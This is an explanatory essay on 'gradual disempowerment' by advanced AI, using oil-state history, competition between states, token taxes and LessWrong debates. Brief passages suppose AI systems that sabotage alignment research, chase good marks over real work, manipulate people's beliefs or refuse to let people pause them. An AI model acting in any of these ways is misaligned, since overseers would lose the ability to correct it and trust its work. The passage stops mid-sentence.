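Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that European states grew out of preparing for war. Wars cost money, so rulers had to bargain with the people who had it, and one thing they conceded was representation. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, then had to call one in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots.

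Rulers elsewhere raised money without conceding much. Prussia and Russia built large armies in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries by taking taxes and recruits from peasants, with the landlords' help. Tilly distinguished rulers like these, who relied on coercion, from those who had to bargain with rich trading cities. Merchants had bargaining power because they could move their money, whereas serfs could not legally leave. If this kind of power matters most, AI threatens skilled workers in rich countries more than it threatens people who never had any.

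Wars also helped to extend the vote. Britain gave it to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, after two years of conscription, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country then took the vote away. Rights can therefore outlast the military need that helped people win them, for at least half a century, though both governments still needed those people's taxes.

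### Oil money

Some governments have needed little tax from their citizens for decades because they live on oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit's group treats them as a warning. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds much more on the comparison. Its title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than others. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the power of those in charge. If AI could do everyone's work, the first reason would disappear and the second would weaken, so states and companies would have little incentive to pay for schools, wages or welfare.

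Drago and Laine's evidence also shows how much rentier states differ. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 per thousand to 109.

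Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan had to fight a rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s. Omanis had little control over the sultan's income, but they could still rebel. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a government with advanced AI, because it could detect nearly all serious threats, and autonomous drones might defeat any uprising.

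Researchers disagree about how far oil harms democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and found that relying more on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it turns democracies into dictatorships.

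Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption long before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but think few countries have them, and note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

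One proposed early warning sign is where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway and Congo get nearly the same share of revenue from natural resources, but their citizens live very differently. A government's sources of revenue may show how little it needs its taxpayers, but they do not predict how it will treat them.

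### Taxing AI instead of oil

Like oil money, taxes on AI profits would give governments a large income that most citizens had done nothing to produce. AI could be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which is partly why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries, while a government funded by AI would have no such reason to develop its people's skills. Governments with oil money also still have to pay soldiers and clerks, whose jobs AI could do. Oil states therefore offer little evidence about how rulers would behave if they needed neither taxpayers nor staff.

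Norway is a poor guide to how a state would behave if it no longer depended on its citizens, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians still do the country's work. Timor-Leste is a harder test. It has paid for most of its public spending with oil and gas revenue since soon after independence in 2002 and has kept holding competitive elections, though its government still relies on human soldiers and officials.

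Ireland is closer in another respect, since its windfall comes from company profits. In recent years companies have paid more than a quarter of its taxes, and a few American multinationals have paid much of that share. Ireland is still a democracy, but many Irish people work for those companies, and an automated economy would not need their work. A government that relies on a few firms also has a strong reason to please them.

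Most countries would not get the windfall, because a handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, make the leading AI models. Other governments could lose their taxes on wages and collect little from AI in return. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did not entrench rulers while foreign companies were taking most of the money. AI companies that kept most of their profits might gain the independence that oil later gave to governments. Drago and Laine expect something like this and describe AI companies as the new rentiers.

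### Competition between states

Rivalry between states might prevent a government from looking after its people even if it wanted to. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that technology determines which kinds of state are possible, and that rivalry determines which of them survive. In one of their examples, bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread more widely.

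An example with invented scores shows how a new technology can leave people worse off even if it makes better societies possible.

| Kind of state | How well people live | How strong the state is | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy with human workers and soldiers | 8 | 7 | With or without AI |
| Automated state that spends almost nothing on people | 3 | 10 | Only with AI |
| Automated state that shares its wealth | 10 | 6 | Only with AI |

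Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within two points of the strongest kind possible. The democracy survives without AI. With AI, a state needs a strength of at least 8, so only states that spend almost nothing on people survive, and people's score falls from 8 to 3. Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A country that taxed its AI companies to provide one could fall behind countries that didn't.

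But the result depends on how weak a state can be and still survive. If being four points behind is safe, the state that shares its wealth survives, and people are better off than before. Weak states often survive today. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and nobody has conquered it. Nuclear weapons and alliances also protect states that are much weaker than their rivals. The great powers compete harder and are building the most advanced AI, so they may feel the pressure most.

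### Everyone, or everyone except a few

This explains how most people could lose their influence over the state, but not how the people running it would lose theirs. Drago and Laine mostly don't claim that they would. They think humans will probably control the powerful organisations "at least for a while", and they worry that the "vast majority of humanity" would no longer matter to those organisations. They treat extinction as only the worst possibility. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody would keep control, and they rely more on culture to explain why people at the top would let this happen.

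In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argued that the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper gives little reason to expect even the most powerful people to lose control if AI is aligned. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people would matter most, and they could have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He asked why these people would compete so fiercely, or let their culture drift so far, that they lost power themselves. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. At worst, he suggested, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems fought, then take whatever those systems had won.

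The LessWrong commenter who asked Kulveit's group for a concrete story had the same doubt, and thought a paper about power concentration would have been more convincing. Others have since worked on power concentration. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned that a small elite could gain real control over the world's political and economic decisions. She thinks this could happen gradually as well as through a coup. The gradual version is much the same process as gradual disempowerment, except that some people end up in control.

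The authors had several replies, one of which was that AI systems might gain property rights. But existing owners and officials would have an obvious interest in keeping out companies with no human owner, so this reply works only if those owners and officials misjudge the danger or come to think that AI systems deserve such rights.

Kulveit replied that leaders control less than they seem to. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive gets status and money in return for doing what the organisation requires. A co-author suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies, and pointed out that politicians already leave harmful systems in place. The commenter answered that shareholders don't understand their companies either, yet still collect the profits.

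Some history supports Kulveit's view of leaders. British monarchs lost most of their power to Parliament but kept the title. For about a century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks left the government to their chief household official, the mayor of the palace. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin, took the throne and sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery. So rulers can lose power by delegating it. But Parliament and Pepin wanted that power and used it for human purposes. These cases look more like one group of people replacing another, or an ordinary takeover, than a state that no one controls.

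The most convincing reply came from an author who described a government installing an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first, and others want them to favour their own country. The instructions become a muddle that rival factions keep rewriting, and the system ends up promoting the growth of one part of the state while everyone else is permanently marginalized. Everyone has ordinary motives, and the AI does roughly what its instructions require. Another commenter, who had been sceptical of the whole paper, agreed that infighting could leave AI with goals seriously at odds with humanity's interests, and that this could be an existential problem. The weak point in the scenario is the claim that the marginalization is permanent, because factions that had rewritten the instructions before could do so again unless they had lost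 the power to.

The authors also pointed to competition. One of them imagined two groups that both use AI, only one of which insists on keeping its people in charge, and expected the other to win. The sceptical commenter thought this depended on whether keeping people in charge weakens a group once or slows its growth indefinitely. Suppose the two groups start out equally strong. If human control takes away a tenth of the first group's strength once, its share of their combined power falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If the first group instead grows by 9% a year while the other grows by 10%, its share falls to about 29% after a century and 1% after five centuries. The commenter expected a one-time loss, which would leave some people in control.

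The two groups could agree to keep people in charge on both sides, but they might not agree on how to divide the benefits, since there is often no obviously fair way to do it. Still, leaders would want a deal for selfish reasons, and they would have decades to reach one if the cost were as small as one percentage point of growth.

The evidence about states therefore favours the view that power will concentrate in some people's hands over the view that all humans will lose control. Oil money has freed rulers from their taxpayers many times, and a ruling family, a party or an electorate has always ended up with the money. Every state so far has served at least some people. But rulers have never had machines that could govern without them, so this history can't rule out a complete loss of human control. That claim still requires a further assumption, such as that keeping humans in control is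 a permanent disadvantage or that a state could have goals nobody can change.

Power concentration could still be terrible for everyone without power, even though keeping them alive would cost little. The sceptical commenter estimated that feeding all of humanity costs around 1% of world output, and that share would shrink if AI made the world much richer. But rulers do not always provide for their people even when they can easily afford to, and Equatorial Guinea's rulers did not.

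## How failure in one system spreads to the others, and what might stop it

States, markets and culture already restrain one another, so if one goes wrong, the others might correct it. A government that no longer needed its citizens, for example, might still have to answer to companies, newspapers and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Influence between systems can hurt people as easily as help them. Using one system to correct another makes people more dependent on the first. And all three systems face the same incentives to adopt AI, so they may weaken at the same time.

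### Influence that works both ways

Their example of harmful influence is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. In 1954 American cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health. They then spent years paying for work that made the danger look uncertain.

The same links later worked against the industry, when doctors, voters and lawyers helped to reduce smoking. The tobacco case shows that influence can go either way, but it doesn't show that the harmful side usually wins. However, the doctors and lawyers who beat the cigarette companies didn't depend on them for a living, and fewer people would have that independence if AI companies supplied most of what an economy produced.

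Misalignment grows when systems pick it up from each other faster than they correct it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy, culture and the state start out equally misaligned, and that every year each one sheds 5% of its own misalignment but picks up 3% of each other system's. With only two systems, each would gain 3% and lose 5%, so misalignment would shrink by 2% a year. With three, each gains 6%, so it grows by 1% a year. All three can therefore keep getting worse even though any two of them would recover. Weakening the links can be enough to reverse this. If each system picked up only 2% from each of the others, misalignment would shrink again.

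Shared incentives further weaken the checks that the economy, culture and the state place on one another. If each system had a 20% chance of failing people over some period, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a single cause made all three fail together, it would be 20%. Kulveit's group thinks AI could be such a cause, because companies that build it profit from resisting regulation, states want its military and economic benefits, and some people want to reduce the stigma against close relationships with AI systems.

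Kulveit and colleagues don't say which system would fail first. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that failure would start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites recommendation algorithms, which it says have radicalised politics and shifted elections. An experiment during the 2020 American election campaign weakens that evidence. Researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in time order, and after three months their political attitudes were much the same as those of users who kept the algorithmic feed. The tobacco industry's influence also began in the economy and spread to culture afterwards, so there may be no single entry point to defend.

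### A state payment in place of wages

Redistribution is the clearest case of a remedy that shifts the burden from one system to another. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, pays $15,000 of it in tax and receives $5,000 in benefits. If AI takes the job, the government can tax the AI company's profits and pay the former worker $40,000 a year. This solves the economic problem. But the government no longer loses $15,000 a year in tax if this person stops working, while the person now stands to lose $40,000 a year, rather than $5,000, if the government stops paying. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people would lose their economic influence over the state while the state gained economic leverage over them.

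"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two more examples of how using one system to correct another can create new risks. A state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they see and say. Giving voters more control over the state leaves it more exposed to whatever has changed the voters' minds.

Tobacco again provides a real case, in which American states punished an industry in a way that gave them a stake in its survival. In 1998 the cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, with payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a judgment. Many state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond, because a bankrupt company would stop paying them.

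A safeguard could hold at several steps of the redistribution case:

| Step | Possible safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wages disappear | People already own shares in AI companies | They may sell the shares |
| The state taxes AI profits | The money goes into an independent fund | Politicians can change the fund's rules |
| The state pays citizens | The constitution guarantees the payment | Someone has to enforce the constitution |
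| The state no longer needs its citizens | Only what people secured earlier | People have little left to bargain with |

Under a 1976 constitutional amendment, Alaska puts part of its oil income into an independent fund whose capital politicians cannot spend. Most residents receive a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, but the amendment doesn't protect that dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he could. The capital has survived while the dividend has shrunk, which suggests that constitutional protection works, but only for what the text covers. Alaska is a mild test of such protection, because its judges and officials are people who live there.

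Broad ownership looks like a stronger safeguard because the income doesn't pass through the government's budget, but people can lose their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs quickly because they needed cash, and within a few years, partly through later insider deals, a small group controlled much of the country's industry. A law against selling would have prevented those sales, but people would then have depended on the state to keep the law. Ownership still seems the best place for a safeguard, because citizens who already own something are harder to ignore than those who have to ask for it, provided that they get their shares while they can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

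### Losing the ability to govern

Institutions might also lose the ability to govern without AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in three steps. First, AI systems that select news for attention make dramatic events look more urgent than slow ones, so governments spend on crises instead of prevention. Second, experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work, and eventually nobody can judge the AI's recommendations. Third, the values people built into the AI stay fixed because nobody can revise them.

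This adds a reason why the loss might be irreversible, which *Gradual Disempowerment* asserts with little explanation. A government that wanted its experts back would have to pay for years of training while AI did the work better and more cheaply. Sahoo also warns about appeal procedures that offer no real chance of changing a decision. If AI systems review the appeals and reject nearly all of them, people may trust the process more even though they have less influence over it.

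Sahoo's support for the argument is much weaker than the argument itself. It comes from a model in which human capacity changes each year like this:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions left to AI − 0.09 if people's judgement goes unused).

With full delegation and no use of human judgement, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and falls to about 6% of its starting level after fifteen years. Sahoo finds that capacity also becomes irrecoverable at slower and faster rates, after anything from 8 to 50 years, and treats this common ending as a sign of robustness. But any positive rates would give the same ending, because nothing in the equation can make capacity rise. If capacity started at 100 and training added back 10 points a year, capacity would settle at 10 ÷ 0.17, or about 59, even under full delegation. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms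 leads to recovery, which the published equation cannot produce.

The data have similar problems. Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that skills fade by 10% to 20% a month, even though that paper is about short-term memory and, going by its title, found no decay. In a case study of the American federal budget, spending on prevention falls from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, supposedly from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. Even if the decline is real, AI had little to do with budgets in most of those years.

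Sahoo's proposals don't depend on the model. One is to give prevention agencies budgets that only a supermajority can change. Another is to reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even when AI would decide better, so that people keep the skill. Sahoo also wants firewalls between systems, such as limits on corporate political spending. Based on the arithmetic above, even partial firewalls could help. In the United States, though, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech, so limiting that spending would probably require a constitutional amendment.

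### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues sort remedies into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems. For the economy, they suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much popular content AI makes. For politics, they would track how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They admit that for many of these systems, nobody has an outside standard to measure alignment against.

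*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI use don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that give them less. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be getting exactly the program she wanted. The post proposes planting decisions that human overseers should reject and counting how many they catch. Suppose a reviewer approves 98% of an AI system's decisions. It could be that 2% are bad and the reviewer catches them all, or that 10% are bad and the reviewer catches a fifth. Planted errors can distinguish these cases, which have the same approval rate. A commenter pointed out that this test still misses overseers who notice a problem but keep quiet, for instance because they fear liability.

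Some researchers want a formula that measures human power, so that AI systems could be built to protect that power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops one and reports that a system pursuing it might have good incentives, but might also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it. The formula doesn't yet cover one person's ability to affect what others can achieve, which is central to politics. People may also be given power they don't know how to use. The post on measurement gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

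Researchers can already measure relevant things such as labour's share of income, where governments get their money, how often chatbot conversations go badly wrong and how many planted errors a reviewer catches. Nobody can yet measure whether people could take control back if they tried. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and it counts disempowerment as permanent only if the score is low and people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. The nearest practical test would be a drill in which a ministry runs without its AI systems for a week, but that would test only one ministry, not a society.

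### Limits on AI

Measures to limit AI's influence include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that these measures usually require giving up something valuable, and that the greater the sacrifice, the more people will try to get round them.

Suppose a rule that a person must approve every purchase above $1 million costs a company $5 million a year in lost speed. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million to make obeying worthwhile. Once AI improves enough that the delay costs $50 million a year, the fine has to exceed $500 million. The company could also obey the letter of the rule by splitting its purchases into smaller ones, or by hiring someone to approve every purchase without review.

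Countries face a similar choice. If some accept the economic cost of limits and others refuse, the strongest economies may end up in the places where people have the least influence. Kulveit's group therefore expects limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. In a follow-up post in May 2025, Kulveit's co-author Raymond Douglas called red tape "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term. That view is reasonable if someone uses the delay to develop a better solution.

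### Stronger people, and whole systems

Faster and more representative democratic procedures could strengthen human influence. So could laws and scientific results that people can follow without AI, or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. For example, a country might require that no law take effect until a random group of citizens can correctly explain what it requires of them. A delegate might read every planning notice in a town and object when its owner would want to.

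Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving people more say doesn't guarantee better results, since a direct democracy might be more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. AI delegates can also serve people unequally. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker AI got worse prices and didn't notice. If richer people had better delegates, the remedy would strengthen them at the expense of others.

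The remaining group, which Kulveit and colleagues call system-wide or "ecosystem" alignment, is the least developed. It would mean learning how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines serving human ends, and their paper offers no rule for doing it. They say nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Douglas suggests some starting points, such as simulating hundreds of interacting AI agents to see which ideas spread, or explaining formally why the American constitution has kept power from becoming centralised. He thinks the problem is difficult because people's society shapes what they want even as they shape it, so giving them more power isn't a full solution.

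Douglas's best guess is that people will have to wait for early aligned AI to solve the problem, though he thinks a solution might set off a scramble for power. Critics such as Shulman and Davidson also expect aligned AI to help. They disagree with Douglas mainly about whether people will still have enough influence to use the solution when it arrives.

### Would better bargaining be enough?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch recommended reducing competitive pressure and studying how AI systems cooperate, including through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by interacting. Douglas agrees that near-perfect bargaining by aligned AI delegates would greatly weaken many of the dangers, but he doesn't think it would remove all of them, because some harmful patterns don't need competition. For example, a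 technology can make people self-destructive, as some drugs do, even if nobody gains an advantage from using it.

Bargaining also favours whoever can manage without a deal. Suppose a government and its citizens can produce 100 together, but without each other the government could produce 20 and the citizens nothing. The gain from agreeing is 80. In the standard model, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the two sides split this gain equally, so the citizens get 40. If machines let the government produce 95 alone, the gain is only 5 and the citizens get 2.5. Both deals are efficient. Critch's research could help rival companies or countries stop a race none of them wants, because each can hurt the others, but it would do much less for people who had already lost their leverage.

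### A tax on AI output

The most detailed recent proposal for replacing lost wage taxes is a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write and that companies bill by. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines it as a surcharge at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

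The cloud companies that run the models would enforce the tax by checking the number of tokens that AI companies report. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at an official reference price. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model from the inside. Irwin and colleagues accept that auditors would need inside access today, because reliable outside checks and standard rates don't exist yet. They also suggest an international register of advanced chips to find companies that avoid the tax by running freely downloadable models on their own machines.

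They would tax only final consumption, because taxing business use could discourage investment. They present the tax as a descendant of the "robot tax", which is meant to stop the tax system favouring machines over workers. But a firm that replaced its accountants with AI agents would not pay the tax, because it would be a business customer.

The revenue would also be small at first. If each of the roughly 130 million American households spent $20 a month on AI, a 10% tax would raise about $3 billion a year. Federal income and payroll taxes raise around $4 trillion, so spending on AI would have to grow enormously before a token tax could replace them.

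A token tax would shift the burden onto the state unless something else protected the state's payments to citizens. Irwin and colleagues warn that governments that depend on AI revenue may neglect their citizens, and they want the tax in place before that happens. Passing it early would bring in money, but a later government could still spend that money on something else. Taxing consumers also wouldn't give the government a reason to keep them prosperous once they live on state payments, since a government that pays out $100 and collects at most $10 of it back in tax would save money by paying less.

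INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* describes a later talk in which Irwin presented the tax as a way to reduce concentrated power. The tax would take some power from AI companies but give it to governments. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to make the public a "co-owner of AI". But taxpayers would receive only what the government decides to provide, whereas an owner's claim lasts beyond an election. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists public ownership, token taxes and a tax on windfall profits as separate options.

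American politicians have begun to take up such ideas. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described plans by progressives to tax tokens or the energy that data centres use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported on a September bill to tax tokens and fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment, with the money going to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Paying people to work would shift less of the burden than sending them cheques, because a government that employs carers has some reason to keep them healthy and trained, and the carers can strike. These advantages would last only as long as voters wanted people rather than machines to look after their parents and children.

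## Whether people would notice and act in time

Taxes on AI, protected funds and shared ownership can preserve people's influence only if people introduce them while they still have some. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* are confident that people will act in time because very capable AI will warn them. Others expect the public to revolt long before a slow decline is complete.

### What a loyal adviser could prevent

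When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on LessWrong in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI advisers could help people avoid losing control. He assumed that AI reliably does what its user intends and that making it do so adds little to its cost (a low "alignment tax"). Under those conditions, he argued, people will ask their AI systems where a new way of running a company or ministry would lead, and will choose something else if the answer is that everyone would lose control. Each shareholder or official could also have an AI representative to look after their interests. If a few organisations still went astray, the others could take them to court, and at worst humanity would lose the resources those few controlled.

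This argument extends the replies that Kosoy and Christiano gave Critch in 2021, but it doesn't rely on people cooperating. Greenblatt expected selfishness to be enough, because board members who want to keep their power would vote against anything that would end it. He accepted that selfish people could in principle damage one another so badly that none kept any power, but he hadn't seen a plausible account of how that would happen.

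One of the paper's authors answered that companies won't have time to consult people, because once software can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that spends hours or weeks on a real one will fail. Greenblatt replied that an AI that really serves its owner can make every decision without waiting for permission, as long as the owner can ask where those decisions are leading and ultimately chooses how to spend the profits.

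He also estimated what caution might cost if alignment were not yet solved. Two AI companies race, and the winner takes everything. Company A doesn't care whether people stay in control, while company B does. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B spends one month on alignment research, which Greenblatt guessed would have an even chance of working. B now wins only if it had a lead of more than a month, so the chance that its people end up in control is

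2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Without the delay, and with alignment already solved, the chance would have been about one half. That is a large loss, but B suffers it only once. The authors expected safety to remain a competitive disadvantage, in which case a careful company would lose ground in every round. Greenblatt also thought his example described an ordinary failure to align AI, made worse by a race, and that calling it gradual disempowerment added little.

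### Cleverer negotiators

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that loyal AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts whether advice is enough when everyone would gain from cooperating and each party does better by holding out. He said he wasn't certain whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty that humans would have missed. But they might also compete to be the first to commit to a tough demand, so that the other side has to give way. The less sophisticated diplomats might refuse any complicated deal because they fear it would eventually make them lose their power.

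Some invented numbers show how better diplomats could make a treaty less likely. Two states can gain 100 by ending their arms race, and they will split it equally unless one of them irrevocably commits itself to demanding more. If one commits to demanding 60, the other does best to accept 40. If both commit, their demands add up to 120, the talks fail and both get nothing. Neither state knows what the other will do. If each commits with probability q, committing and staying flexible pay equally well when

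60(1 − q) = 40q + 50(1 − q),

which gives q = 20%. Both commit 4% of the time. Now suppose better diplomats can make a demand for 90 believable. The same calculation gives q = 80%, and the talks fail 64% of the time, although each diplomat serves its own state faithfully.

The result changes if each side can see whether the other has already committed. The slower state would then accept what was left, and the arms race would end in a very unequal treaty. AI would therefore help most by making commitments visible, which requires states to let rivals inspect their systems.

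Duvenaud's historical example was the First World War. Many people saw it coming, and some of their efforts to prevent it helped cause it. In a more encouraging case, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962 and agreed less than a year later to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Their leaders were no cleverer than those of 1914, but they had just had a very clear warning.

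In another analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other people in the city, and some companies and governments, care only about their own growth. The representatives can see the danger, but they can't make money as freely as people who have no monkeys to look after, and they gradually become few and powerless. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Even the monkeys who own index funds eventually sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

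The analogy assumes that many powerful humans don't serve any monkey. Greenblatt claims that if alignment is solved, every powerful AI system will serve some person. The analogy therefore doesn't refute his claim, but it illustrates what could happen to people whose representatives are weaker than everyone else's.

### Advice without wisdom

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. People's preferences can conflict. For example, someone may want to live a long life but never hear about their drinking. An AI that doesn't mention the drinking is following a real preference, even if the person dies early. Byrnes therefore rejected an inference he found in Christiano's replies to Critch, that if people end up miserable or dead, their AI can't have been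 aligned with them.

Developers could build AI that gives more weight to what people would want after careful thought. The wisdom would then come from the developers, and Byrnes saw three problems with that. People who weren't yet wise would still decide which AI to build and buy. Working out what people would want after careful thought is a hard philosophical problem. Such an AI would also change its users on purpose, so they would not fully control it. Byrnes argued both sides and did not settle on either. Claude's users rated conversations that risked distorting their view of reality more highly than average, which supports his first worry.

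People can also hear good advice and reject it. One of the authors imagined an honest AI that offers to build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, but which will keep its owner in business. If the owner accepts such offers repeatedly, the chance that every successor is aligned falls below half at the seventh:

0.9^7 ≈ 48%.

The number of people who have to follow good advice depends on what they are trying to protect. If only 1% of people follow it and invest accordingly, they can keep their own share of the world's resources. One commenter described this as perhaps a one-time hundredfold cut in human control, after which the 1% could help others do better. A treaty needs far more participants. If half the relevant leaders let their AI systems negotiate a limit and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race goes on. Another example from the discussion is early 2020,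 when American regulations kept many laboratories from testing people for Covid. If half the officials had asked an AI how to allow the tests and the other half had asked how to follow the rules without embarrassment, the restrictions might well have stayed.

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thought AI advisers would more plausibly fail to warn people about a future much worse than it could have been than about one in which everybody died. Starvation is bad whatever a person's priorities, but whether it is bad to live comfortably without influence depends on what the person cares about, and an adviser that defers to its user may never raise the question.

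### Whom the adviser works for

Kulveit asked who would be consulting these advisers. He thought current AI systems were not aligned to individual users and that nobody was seriously trying to make them so. He imagined a citizen asking a wise and honest AI about the country's future. The AI confirms that people are gradually losing power and says that preventing this would take massive government reform. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead.

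Duvenaud said that nearly everyone agrees AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but that it is less clear whether a government would let it help them organise a very effective protest. He suggested that the state might keep fully obedient AI for itself and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

Kulveit's joke does not clearly distinguish reforming a government from overthrowing it. In a democracy, an AI that obeys the law can still help someone found a party, lobby a minister or sue a government department. The restriction matters most where opposition is a crime, or where an AI company finds political advice too risky to sell.

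Greenblatt accepted that some people would deceive others about what was happening, including by denying them access to good advisers. But he couldn't believe that very powerful people would let themselves be deceived by the organisations they run without first asking for advice. Kulveit's objection is therefore more convincing about citizens than about rulers, which again suggests that a few people would keep power while the rest lose it.

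### Whether AI can stay slightly misaligned

AI advisers might also be slightly unreliable. The version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson found most distinctive depends on AI staying somewhat misaligned for a long time without seeking power. He doubted that this could last, because AI systems working on alignment would either fix the problem or sabotage the work.

Davidson also considered systems that don't care about the research and only want good marks for it. These would do poor work but wouldn't hide it, so people would probably notice and try again. They might then succeed, or they might accidentally create AI that seeks power. He allowed that they might also keep failing, and thought the theory of gradual disempowerment would be most useful in that case.

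People closer to Kulveit's view expect alignment to improve gradually, with no single point at which people can hand over all the work to AI. Some flaws might show only over decades. Companies might also build AI that excels at profitable tasks but is poor at foreseeing slow social harm, a skill that is hard to learn from training data. A critic replied that gradual improvement might still take only months or a few years.

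A simple model shows what would have to be true for moderate misalignment to last. Score misalignment, m, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each year's research removes

0.4 × m × (1 − m),

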